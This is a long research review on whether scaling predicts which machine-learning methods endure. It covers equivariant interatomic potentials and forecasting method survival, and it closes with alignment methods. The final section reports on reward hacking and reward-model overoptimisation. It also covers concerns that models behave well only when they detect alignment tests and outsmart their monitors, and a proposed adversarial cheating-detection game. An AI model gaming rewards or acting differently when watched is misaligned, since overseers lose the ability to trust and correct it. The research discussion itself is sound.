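Physical symmetries hold exactly, while the assumptions behind convolution hold only approximately. Suppose the force on one atom of a water molecule is (1, 0, 0), along the *x* axis. If the whole molecule turns by 90 degrees about the *z* axis, its energy must stay the same and the force must turn with it, becoming (0, 1, 0). The energy is *invariant* to rotation, and the force is *equivariant* to rotation, as a convolution's output is equivariant to shifts.

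An equivariant network gets both right by construction. An ordinary network might predict (0.05, 0.97, 0) for the turned molecule and a slightly different energy. It can learn to be nearly equivariant by training on randomly rotated copies of each example, a form of *data augmentation*.

Chemists use such networks as *interatomic potentials*, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Quantum-mechanical calculations are accurate but take too long for large systems, so researchers train networks to approximate their results.

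### A constant lead

The cleanest scaling comparison uses colliding objects instead of molecules. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary Transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. They simulated scenes of three to ten rigid objects that fall and hit one another. Each network was given a scene at two moments and had to predict where every object would be at a third. Both networks ignored the order of their inputs and kept each object rigid, so they differed mainly in whether the symmetry of space was built in.

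With few training scenes, the equivariant Transformer did much better than the ordinary one. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary Transformer could train on each scene thousands of times.

Augmentation did not close the gap in compute. When every scene was new, rotated copies added nothing, and the equivariant Transformer still had about half the loss of the ordinary one at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP. These are the fitted curves:

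| Transformer | Fitted loss | 95% interval for the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.03 · *C*^(−0.268) | 0.213 to 0.284 |
| Equivariant | 0.14 · *C*^(−0.236) | 0.212 to 0.267 |

This lead is large, since the ordinary Transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. The data don't show whether the lead is constant or shrinks slowly, because the intervals for the exponents overlap almost completely. Taken literally, the curves imply that the ratio between the losses falls from 2.3 to 1.8 over the tested range and that the curves would cross near 10^27 FLOP.

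The equivariant network's lead may also be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues measured compute in theoretical FLOP, but runs with the same FLOP count differed in duration by up to tenfold. The equivariant network consisted of many small operations that left the chips idle some of the time. Better software might fix this, but until then, slow code could cancel most of the gain.

### A growing lead

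In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four architectures on up to 34 million molecules and found that the lead of the more geometric designs grew with compute. All four use *message passing*, in which the model repeatedly updates each atom's vector using information from other atoms. In the table, *γ* is the scaling exponent for compute, *α* for model size and *β* for data. The last column follows from *γ*.

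| Architecture | How it handles rotation | *γ* | *α* | *β* | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Has to learn it | 0.142 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 132× |
| EGNN | Tracks vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 55× |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 15× |
| eSEN | Tracks more detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 6× |

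The same ranking held with compute measured in GPU-hours, so it does not depend on ignoring slow operations. Within eSEN, more directional detail gave a better exponent.

Teaching symmetry through the loss did not work as well as building it into the network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave the unconstrained network five randomly rotated copies of each molecule and added its errors on those copies to the loss. Each training step then took six times as much compute, and the compute exponent did not change. Averaging the trained network's predictions over several rotations improved the coefficient but not the exponent. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

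The table is weaker evidence for symmetry itself than it seems. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have built-in rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403 because they differ in how richly they describe the arrangement of atoms. The closest test of symmetry alone is the step from no built-in symmetry to EGNN, which raises the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result might therefore be better described as showing that expressive geometric features improve scaling.

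The experiments were also small, since each model had to fit on one GPU with 40 GB of memory. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned three of the architectures at about a million parameters and took eSEN's settings from earlier work. They left out plain Transformers, which became unstable as they grew, so the unconstrained model was a basic message-passing network. That network got worse with added depth and is unlikely to be the best simpler alternative.

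### Transformers that learn the symmetry

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, did get a plain Transformer to work. They took the architecture of Llama 2, a language model, removed its encoding of word order, and gave it the raw coordinates of atoms. The model had no built-in rotational symmetry and no list of which atoms were close enough to interact. They pretrained it to predict molecular data as a sequence of tokens, then fine-tuned it to predict energies and forces, randomly rotating the molecules in both stages.

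They compared it with a small version of eSEN, using the same 4 million training examples and similar compute for both. The errors are for molecules whose compositions did not appear in the training data.

| | eSEN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training compute | about 10^20 FLOP | 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Energy error | 129.8 meV | 118.0 meV |
| Force error | 13.0 meV/Å | 18.4 meV/Å |
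| Time per prediction | 26.3 ms | 17.2 ms |

The Transformer was 9% better at predicting energy but 41% worse at predicting forces, which matter more than energy in most simulations. It was faster despite its size, because chips and software suit Transformers well. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the model's predicted forces rotated with it almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

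This result is evidence against the idea that unconstrained networks in general scale badly. Extending Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves to 10^20 FLOP gives their unconstrained network an error about 27 times that of eSEN. The Transformer's errors are much closer to eSEN's than that, so the exponent of 0.142 probably reflects one weak architecture rather than unconstrained networks in general. But Kreiman and colleagues compared the Transformer with eSEN at only one compute budget, so their results don't show whether the Transformer catches up as compute increases.

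AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind, is the most famous model to abandon equivariance. AlphaFold 2 built its structures with a form of attention that gave the same result however the protein was rotated. AlphaFold 3 replaced that part with a diffusion model that works directly on atomic coordinates and learns about rotation from randomly rotated examples. According to Brehmer and colleagues, neither AlphaFold 3's developers nor another group, which generates the shapes of small molecules, found any benefit from equivariance.

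AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without built-in rotational symmetry. It doesn't show how much the symmetry helped, because its designers also changed the generation method and the range of molecules. A diffusion model also repeats its prediction many times per structure, so slow equivariant operations would add more computing time.

### Which interatomic models lead in 2026?

Matbench Discovery, the main public ranking of interatomic potentials for materials, tests whether models can identify stable crystals. Half of its combined score comes from this task, 40% from the quality of predicted vibrations (phonons), and 10% from predicted crystal shapes.

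In early 2026, PET-OAM-XL, an unconstrained model from a Swiss university laboratory, reached first place on a ranking long dominated by Meta, according to EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026). The model applies a Transformer to each atom's neighbourhood and learns rotation from data (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, 2026). It needed more passes over the data than equivariant models, but each pass took less compute.

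By late November it had dropped to eighth. These are selected entries:

| Rank | Model | Built-in rotational symmetry | Parameters | Combined score | Phonon error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPA-4.1-Max | Very likely | 99 million | 0.913 | 0.081 |
| 6 | EquiformerV3 | Yes | 30 million | 0.902 | 0.118 |
| 8 | PET-OAM-XL | No | 730 million | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| 11 | eSEN | Yes | 30 million | 0.888 | 0.170 |
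| 19 | Orb v3 | No | 26 million | 0.861 | 0.210 |
| 42 | EquiformerV2 (medium) | Yes | 87 million | 0.558 | 1.771 |

The ranking does not label models by symmetry, so the third column is based on other sources. *DPA4* (2026) introduces the model family that includes the top-ranked DPA-4.1-Max. The family's design relies on SO(2) convolution, which reduces the computation equivariant networks need, so DPA-4.1-Max very likely has the symmetry built in. *EquiformerV3* (2026) describes a Transformer that is equivariant to the symmetries of three-dimensional space.

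Equivariant models therefore seem to lead narrowly. Built-in rotational symmetry is still useful at the frontier, but it is no longer necessary. EquiformerV3 scores slightly above PET-OAM-XL with a twenty-fourth of the parameters and the same training data. However, all seven models ranked above PET-OAM-XL are newer, and the ranking doesn't control for training compute. On a set of drug-like and biological molecules, Bigi and colleagues' unconstrained design beat eSEN on energy in all seven categories and on forces in five, using what they estimate was similar compute.

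### Which facts are worth building in?

Bigi and colleagues suggest why a network can do without built-in rotational symmetry but not without other exact facts. They estimated how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to be trained on to learn each symmetry, assuming that the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 Å. An atom 4 Å from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 200 Å². Dividing the sphere into squares 0.1 Å wide gives about 20,000 positions.

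| Symmetry | Copies needed | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 | Some models build it in |
| Rotation | about 20,000 | Many build it in, and several recent ones don't |
| Shifting a crystal with a 10 Å repeating cell | about 1,000,000 | Nearly all build it in |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10^32 | Nearly all build it in |

A large data set already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so 20,000 copies is feasible. The other extreme is too pessimistic as a forecast, because networks generalise instead of memorising every case. Kreiman and colleagues gave their Transformer an artificial ordering of the atoms, and it learned to ignore the order almost completely. Reordering the atoms changed its energy predictions by less than 5 meV on average. They still advise building this symmetry in, because it is easy to do.

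Conservation of energy is an exact fact with no simple form of augmentation. A force is the negative slope of the energy,

*f*ⱼ = −∂*V*/∂*r*ⱼ,

where *V* is the energy and *r*ⱼ is the position of atom *j*. A network can respect this by predicting only the energy and computing the forces from its slope. Predicting forces directly is two to three times faster, but then nothing guarantees that a simulation conserves energy.

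The medium EquiformerV2 in the ranking has built-in rotational symmetry but predicts forces directly instead of computing them from the energy. It identifies stable crystals about as well as eSEN, but its phonon error is more than ten times as large. Orb v3 computes forces from the energy but has no built-in rotational symmetry, and its phonon error is 0.210. The two models differ in other ways, but every model in the top 41 computes forces from the energy. Bigi and colleagues found more generally that direct-force models with equal or better test accuracy often did worse in practical calculations.

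Even so, a model that needs the constraint in the end can do most of its training without it. Bigi and colleagues pretrained with direct forces, then switched to conservative forces for fine-tuning. This saves compute and often improves accuracy.

Learning a symmetry only approximately can also cause problems in some uses. In one titanium crystal structure, the forces on the atoms cancel out, but the balance is unstable. An equivariant model predicts exactly zero force, so the atoms don't move. PET-OAM's predictions were slightly asymmetric, which was enough to shift the atoms into a different structure. This can help in a search for stable materials, but it is a nuisance when software needs to recognise the original symmetry. Averaging predictions over rotations reduces the error but takes more computation.

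So the first half of the hypothesis is too simple. An exact fact is safe to build in because it excludes only wrong answers, but whether it keeps helping also depends on how much data and compute it would take to learn the fact, and on how much enforcing it slows the hardware. Symmetry under reordering atoms takes little computation to enforce and can be very hard to learn, so almost everyone builds it in. Rotational symmetry is learnable and awkward to enforce, so neither building it in nor learning it has a clear advantage.

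The second half also needs qualifying. Convolution fits it well, because convolution's approximate assumptions helped most when images were scarce. But at each step, most leading interatomic models still ignore interactions beyond a fixed distance, commonly 6 Å. This is an approximation, because electrical forces reach further. Kreiman and colleagues' Transformer, which had no such limit, learned to concentrate on atoms within roughly 6 to 12 Å in its early layers. Its later layers attended to more distant atoms when an atom was isolated. The fixed distance is a good guess, though a learned one may eventually replace it.

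Built-in guesses may last longest where more compute can't supply more feedback. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) calculate that a million one-hour tests would take 114 years if run one after another. They studied how to write fast GPU code, where a test takes minutes. They had a language model follow the habits of human programmers by first making the code run, then making it correct, and only then making it fast. This beat the existing search methods they tried, across several model sizes. The result is early and covers one task, and part of the built-in order is close to an exact fact, since code that doesn't run can't be correct.

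## Could scalability have picked the survivors in advance?

Most of the evidence so far comes from explaining outcomes that were already known, such as why attention lasted and capsule networks did not. This is easier than predicting which methods will last, because a prediction is made while the outcome is still open and can turn out wrong. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, for example, dates from 2025. They measured the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM eight years after the Transformer appeared and long after it had won.

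### Problems with judging afterwards

Sutton drew his lesson from 70 years of research, but he supported it with cases in which general methods had won. Most new methods have little lasting influence. *ArchSpace* counts 2,919 papers between November 2023 and October 2026 that changed a language model's architecture and tested the change. Suppose 10 of those changes last, and all 10 looked scalable at first. If 500 changes that didn't last looked just as scalable, a forecaster who picked every change that looked scalable would be right about 2% of the time. Studying only the famous winners would hide this low success rate, because it leaves out the 500 failures.

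People can also change what they mean by "general" once they know the winner. In slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Rogers (2026) separates the slogan about scale from Sutton's historical claim and asks whose knowledge counts. Genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by mutation and selection, are a general form of search and can use almost any amount of computation. Yet *From inference to prediction* (2026), which compares how often researchers in different fields used each technique before and after 2015, finds that genetic algorithms lost ground. A defender of the lesson could reply that they never used computation well enough, but could also have cited them as proof if they had won.

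Popularity also changes the measurements. People write faster code for a popular method, tune it more carefully and design chips that suit it, which is the hardware lottery. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that default settings in popular codebases, such as the final learning rate and the weight decay, substantially affect how optimizers rank. A new method may do badly just because those defaults suit an older one. So a scaling curve measured years after a method became popular is partly a result of the method's success, and possibly also a cause of it.

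### Ten methods in a table

The table below sorts ten methods by what people had reason to expect of them in their first year or two and by whether they met the five-year standard for endurance.

| | Lasted | Did not last |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors or early tests suggested good scaling | Transformer attention, next-token pretraining, mixture of experts | MLP-Mixer, Performer |
| Little early evidence of good scaling | Layer normalisation, Adam, diffusion | Capsule networks, GANs |

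Three of the five methods in each row lasted, so early signs of scalability predict nothing here. But several of the placements are open to dispute:

- **Mixture of experts.** The inventors of the Switch Transformer promoted it as a way to build very large models, but the slope that Tay and colleagues measured in 2022 pointed the other way.
- **Diffusion.** In 2020 the evidence came mostly from small pictures. By the end of 2022, Peebles and Xie had shown steady improvement with compute, so a forecaster at that point would have put diffusion in the top row.
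- **GANs.** They appeared in 2014 and were still the best image generators in 2020, so they arguably lasted and were then replaced. Adversarial training also survives as a component of some fast diffusion methods.
- **Performer.** Leading models now use other forms of linear attention. Performer counts as a failure only because the survival of an idea does not count as endurance.

MLP-Mixer is a clearer case of a method that fell short of its early promise. It appeared in 2021 as an image network without attention, and its inventors reported that it gained even more from larger data sets than Vision Transformers did. Tay and colleagues then put its mixing layers into a language model. The loss kept falling as compute grew, but scores on language tasks got slightly worse. They called Mixers and Performers "high risk options" for an expensive training run, and that warning has held up well.

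Normalisation and Adam lasted, although neither is known to give a better scaling exponent. Normalisation makes deep networks easier to train by keeping the signals inside them at a steady size, but improvements of this kind hardly changed the slope of the Transformer's scaling curve.

Adam is an optimizer from 2014 that adjusts each weight's step size according to that weight's recent gradients. AdamW is the version in common use. Adam's inventors recommended it for problems with a lot of data or many parameters, so one could argue that it belongs in the top row. But Adam seems to have lasted mainly because its rivals' advantages were small or temporary, as in the tests by Wen and colleagues. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that Lion and Signum, which use only the sign of each update, could beat AdamW with large batches but lost that advantage in larger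 models. Adam may now be becoming one component of a method rather than the whole method, since *ArchSpace* trains its reference models with a combination of Muon and AdamW.

One clear example of each is enough to show that some scalable methods don't last and some less scalable ones do, but a table this small can't show how often either happens. If five of ten methods lasted, and four of those five had looked scalable, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in ten. If 60% of apparently scalable methods lasted and 30% of the others did, a study would need about 42 methods of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need a fair sample, and these ten methods are in the table because people remember them.

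### Slopes from 2022, checked in 2026

The 2022 comparison by Tay and colleagues allows a slightly fairer test, because its measurements predate the current generation of models. It gives slopes for eleven designs, all from 2021 or earlier. A higher slope means faster improvement with compute. Besides those already described, the designs include ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, and the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network.

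| Design | Slope for loss | Slope for task scores | Loss at base size | In leading language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Universal Transformer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.91 | No |
| Gated linear units | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1.71 | Yes, mostly as SwiGLU |
| Funnel Transformer | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.83 | No |
| Evolved Transformer | 0.44 | 0.22 | 1.79 | No |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 0.43 | 0.21 | 1.70 | No |
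| Lightweight convolution | 0.32 | 0.13 | 1.95 | No |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.32 | −0.03 | 1.90 | No |
| Performer | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.23 | No |
| Switch Transformer | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.66 | Yes, as mixture of experts |
| ALBERT | 0.08 | −0.12 | 2.28 | No |

Each column can be scored as a forecast by pairing every design that lasted with every one that did not, and counting how often the one that lasted has the better value in that column. Guessing would score 50%. The last column of the next table leaves out the Transformer because it was already the standard in 2022.

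| Measure | Pairs ranked correctly | Without the Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for loss | 67% | 50% |
| Slope for task scores | 83% | 75% |
| Loss at base size | 92% | 94% |

The slope for loss predicted the survivors no better than guessing once the Transformer was left out, while the loss at a single medium size predicted them very well. The slope did poorly mainly because the largest Switch Transformer was badly scaled, which worsened that design's slope. This was a mistake in one experiment, but such mistakes easily spoil fitted slopes. The comparison of losses is reasonably fair because the base models used roughly similar compute, except for the Universal Transformer, which used more. However, only three designs lasted, and some developers had adopted gated units before the paper came out.

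### Twenty years of computer vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, looked for a pattern in a much larger sample. They drew about 200 papers a year at random from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024, which gave them 3,969 papers. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read each title and abstract and gave it 0 to 10 points on each of these criteria:

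- learning from data over hand engineering;
- search over rules of thumb;
- improvement with more computation;
- general over specialised methods;
- fundamental principles over imitation of human thought or biology.

The sum measures a paper's agreement with the bitter lesson. The three models agreed fairly well on everything except the last criterion. Yousefi and Collins then tested, separately for each year, how well the total predicted the logarithm of a paper's citations. These are selected years, with correlations and percentages worked out from their regressions:

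| Year | Correlation | Variation explained | Change in citations per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.08 | 0.7% | +3% |
| 2010 | 0.01 | 0.0% | +1% |
| 2015 | 0.41 | 17.0% | +15% |
| 2017 | 0.36 | 13.3% | +20% |
| 2021 | −0.04 | 0.2% | −2% |
| 2024 | 0.30 | 9.2% | +14% |

In the median year, the total score explained under 3% of the variation. The five scores used separately explained more, from 2.7% in 2005 to 31.3% in 2017, but splitting a total into its parts can never explain less. Higher scores for computation usually went with more citations. Higher scores for search went with fewer citations in every year from 2016 to 2021, although Sutton named search as one of the two methods that scale. The five scores are highly correlated, so the estimates of their separate effects are unreliable.

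The ratings were also made with hindsight, because the language models had learned from text written after deep learning became dominant. The instructions also list deep learning as an example of both learning and generality, with hand-designed features as the opposite. A high score may therefore mean little more than that a paper used deep learning. The correlation was strongest from 2015 to 2017, when deep learning was taking over computer vision, which fits this interpretation. The sample output in *Learning the Bitter Lesson* gives 43 points out of 50 to the abstract that introduced the Transformer. A language model trained only on text from before 2015 would rate papers from 2015 more fairly. Yousefi and Collins note that they had no ratings from human experts to check against.

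### Why citations are a weak measure of endurance

Citation counts measure attention, and a total doesn't show whether a method was popular briefly or used steadily. Capsule networks inspired many papers without entering leading systems. Researchers also cite methods to criticise them or to beat them in a comparison. Older papers had also had more time to gather citations, since Yousefi and Collins collected their counts in July 2024, 19 years after the 2005 papers and about a month after the 2024 conference.

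Who publishes also matters. *ArchSpace* found that papers written only by university and independent researchers made up about a third of the work on language model architecture but received less than 10% of the citations. Industry has more compute, so better experiments may explain some of the gap, but well-known laboratories also attract readers.

Counting use is better. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) counts how many scientific papers adopt a given language model each year, then estimates when its use peaks and when it falls below half the peak. These estimates were possible for 57 models, but not for models whose use was still rising, which may be the ones that last longest. The paper also tracks individual releases, and a method can outlast the release that used it. For example, nearly every language model still uses pretraining, although few papers still use GPT-2.

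Other work on persistence suggests that compute is only one influence. According to *From inference to prediction*, linear and logistic regression lost share in engineering and medicine but roughly kept it in the social sciences and humanities. One likely reason is that researchers there often want to know how much each factor matters, and regression makes this easy to see. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studies researchers instead of methods. At two leading machine learning conferences, those who stayed close to their earlier topics published more but had less impact. This is consistent with Sutton's complaint that people grow attached to an approach, though it doesn't show that they kept the less scalable approaches.

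### A fair forward test

A fair test would settle its rules before anyone knew the results:

1. Choose methods by a written rule, for example every architecture change proposed in a given three months, and name the best simpler rival of each.
2. Train each method and its rival at several small budgets, on the same data and with the same amount of tuning.
3. Fit the curves, then publish the predicted gain at a larger budget and the probability that leading systems will use the method in five years.
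4. Train both at the larger budget and check the predicted gain.
5. After five years, check which methods leading systems use, with definitions written down at the start.
6. Compare the forecasts with others based only on early popularity.

The small runs have to vary both model size and the number of training tokens per parameter. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends a grid that covers both, because optimizer rankings change with each. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends that researchers report how many settings they tried for each optimizer and whether every baseline got the same tuning budget.

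*ArchSpace* comes closest to carrying out steps 2 to 4. It fitted loss curves for designs based on Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 at five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, froze the curves, and then trained larger models with up to nearly ten times as much compute. All four predicted losses were within 0.5% of the measured ones.

The frozen curves were less accurate for 1-billion-parameter models trained on about 150 billion tokens, roughly ten times as many tokens per parameter as in the small runs. They predicted losses of 2.526 for the Qwen3.5 design and 2.552 for the OLMo3 design, and the measured losses were 2.488 and 2.537. The curves ranked the two designs correctly, but the measured gap was almost twice the predicted one. Part of the difference may come from the training settings, which the researchers tuned for Qwen3.5 and reused for OLMo3.

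Before training a 25-billion-parameter model with 10^23 FLOP, the open research project Marin published a forecast of the model's final loss. The forecast came from a scaling law, used a 300th of the compute, and was accurate to within 0.2%. But it covered only one training recipe, so it doesn't show whether scaling laws can predict which of two methods will win.

The best evidence about rankings concerns training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models of 14 sizes on 25 data sets. They measured *decision accuracy*, the share of data set pairs for which small models' results correctly predict which data set is better for large models. Rankings from 150-million-parameter models were right for about 80% of pairs at 1 billion parameters, using roughly a fortieth of the compute. Decision accuracy is a rescaled form of Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation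 (*Signal and Noise*, 2025), and 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating scaling laws, and none beat this simple ranking for the same compute. As with the designs from 2022, performance at one size was at least as informative as a fitted trend.

However, testing at one size is not always enough to show which method scales better. *Kunlun* (2026) compares designs for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. At the smallest size, 6 billion FLOP, the Kunlun design and a rival called InterFormer each improved on the baseline by 0.31%. At 180 billion, Kunlun's gain was 0.79% and InterFormer's was 0.50%.

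*Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used small versions of recommendation models to forecast which changes would help at full size. It tested 14 changes on one model and 7 on another, and the small versions used 79% to 88% less compute. For the first model, the rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.80. Only six of the 14 changes made a bigger difference than repeating the same run, and the forecast put all six in the right order. Small runs can therefore find the changes that matter, at least when the full run uses only five to eight times as much compute.

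Longer forecasts depend heavily on assumptions. Lourie and colleagues compared normalising before each block with normalising after it, using roughly as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. They already knew the accepted answer. Normalising before each block stayed ahead when they assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss. When they let that loss differ between designs, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and normalising after each block came out ahead.

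None of these studies includes the five-year check. The closest is a public forecast on the prediction site Metaculus (2024), which includes no scaling curves. There, 19 forecasters gave a 98% chance that Transformers will still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. They could see how popular Transformers already were, so even a correct forecast would not show that they had identified the winner by its scalability.

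## Does more compute make trained behaviour and oversight safer?

Most of the methods discussed so far make models more capable, and researchers can compare them by an agreed measure such as loss. An *alignment method* is a technique for making an AI system behave as intended, or for checking whether it does. When researchers call such a method "scalable", they can mean any of three things:

1. It gives better results with more compute.
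2. It keeps working on stronger models.
3. It lets weaker supervisors judge stronger systems.

The bitter lesson concerns only improvement with compute. Scalable oversight is a different problem, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did much better than either the model or the people alone. This would be progress in oversight even if extra compute added nothing. Conversely, a filter for harmful answers might improve steadily with more training and still fail against a stronger model that words such answers differently.

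### The sweet lesson

The *sweet lesson*, a corollary drawn from Sutton's essay in 2025, is that solutions to AI safety should also improve with compute. Several research programmes already aim for this. In *deliberative alignment*, a model reasons about a written safety policy before it answers, and more compute lets it reason for longer. In *debate*, two AI assistants argue in front of a judge, and a longer debate should make the judge more confident of reaching the truth. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate the risk that an action leads to catastrophe, and its estimates should approach the correct value as compute grows. Some interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, are also meant to improve with compute.

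On this argument, a method that improves with compute approaches some limit, and theorists should establish what that limit is and whether it is safe. Experimenters can then check whether the theory's conditions hold in practice, for example whether training has converged. For debate, theorists would ask whether honest argument is the winning strategy, and experimenters would test whether trained debaters adopt it. For deliberative alignment, the question is whether the best solution to the training problem is a model that has absorbed the policy or one that has learned shortcuts.

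Sutton generalised from seventy years of results, but there is no comparable record of alignment methods outperforming others because they scaled. The sweet lesson is therefore a recommendation about what to work on. It makes most sense as a warning that if compute keeps making models more capable, a safety method that gains nothing from compute may not keep up.

### McAleer's case and Brown's doubts

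The safety researcher Stephen McAleer makes the stronger claim that safe superintelligence requires alignment methods that use a lot of compute. Fellow researcher Noam Brown presented the case on McAleer's behalf in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* and explained his own disagreements with it.

McAleer says developers used to pretrain a model and then align it with a fairly small amount of further training. Today they also put models through long reinforcement learning, which makes them more capable, more goal-directed and, in his view, harder to align. He thinks a little alignment training at the end won't be enough, because a model may learn to tell the alignment exercises from real work and behave well only in the exercises. He also expects strong models to outsmart the smaller, more trustworthy models that monitor them.

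His main proposal is to train a robust grader in a two-player game, similar to the one in a generative adversarial network. The generator looks for behaviour that cheats on a task without seeming to, and the discriminator tries to tell cheating from honest work. The correct answers are known, so each success by the generator becomes a training example for the discriminator. Developers would then use the grader throughout reinforcement learning and after release.

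Brown agreed that more capable agents make alignment harder, but doubted that this is a new kind of problem. He thought long reinforcement learning amplifies familiar problems such as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. He also thought a weaker model might be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is the easier task. He pointed out that the proposed game only works on tasks where someone knows whether the model cheated, so developers would have to hope that the grader's skill transfers to other tasks.

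### Optimising a flawed reward

The best-measured alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b))).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. But the score is a *proxy measure*, a stand-in for what people want, and a model can raise it without giving better answers.

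*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how far one can safely optimise a model against such a score. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of these labels and served as the proxies. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which stood for the true reward.

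They measured optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over the new model's answers, the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Gao and colleagues used its square root, *d*. The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence is then

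log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

so picking the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of 1.84 and a *d* of 1.35.

For best-of-*n*, the true reward followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

It starts at zero, peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) with a height of *α*²/(4*β*), and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. The table uses invented coefficients, with *α* = 1 throughout.

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | True reward if *β* = 0.1 | True reward if *β* = 0.05 |
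|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 225 | −7.50 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 400 | −20.00 | 0 |

With *β* = 0.1, all the benefit is gone by *d* = 10, and further optimisation makes the model worse than it was at the start. The proxy score keeps rising, so the decline can't be detected from it.

Gao and colleagues arrived at this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions then held at *n* = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1).

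They interpret the two coefficients as different failures. Random errors in the proxy waste some of the optimisation on noise, which lowers *α*. This alone would slow the improvement without reversing it. The reversal comes from *β*, which reflects answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

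### What a better reward model buys

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so the true reward peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size. In the table, halving *β* doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. More preference data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

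The results for stronger models were also modestly encouraging. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, though, and neither model could deliberately deceive its reward model. They warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

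Later research has measured how slowly the benefit of data grows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show in a simplified mathematical model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, extra optimisation brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The number of comparisons therefore determines how much optimisation is worthwhile, and it has to grow enormously to justify a little more. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only 40%. Doubling it would take about 130 billion.

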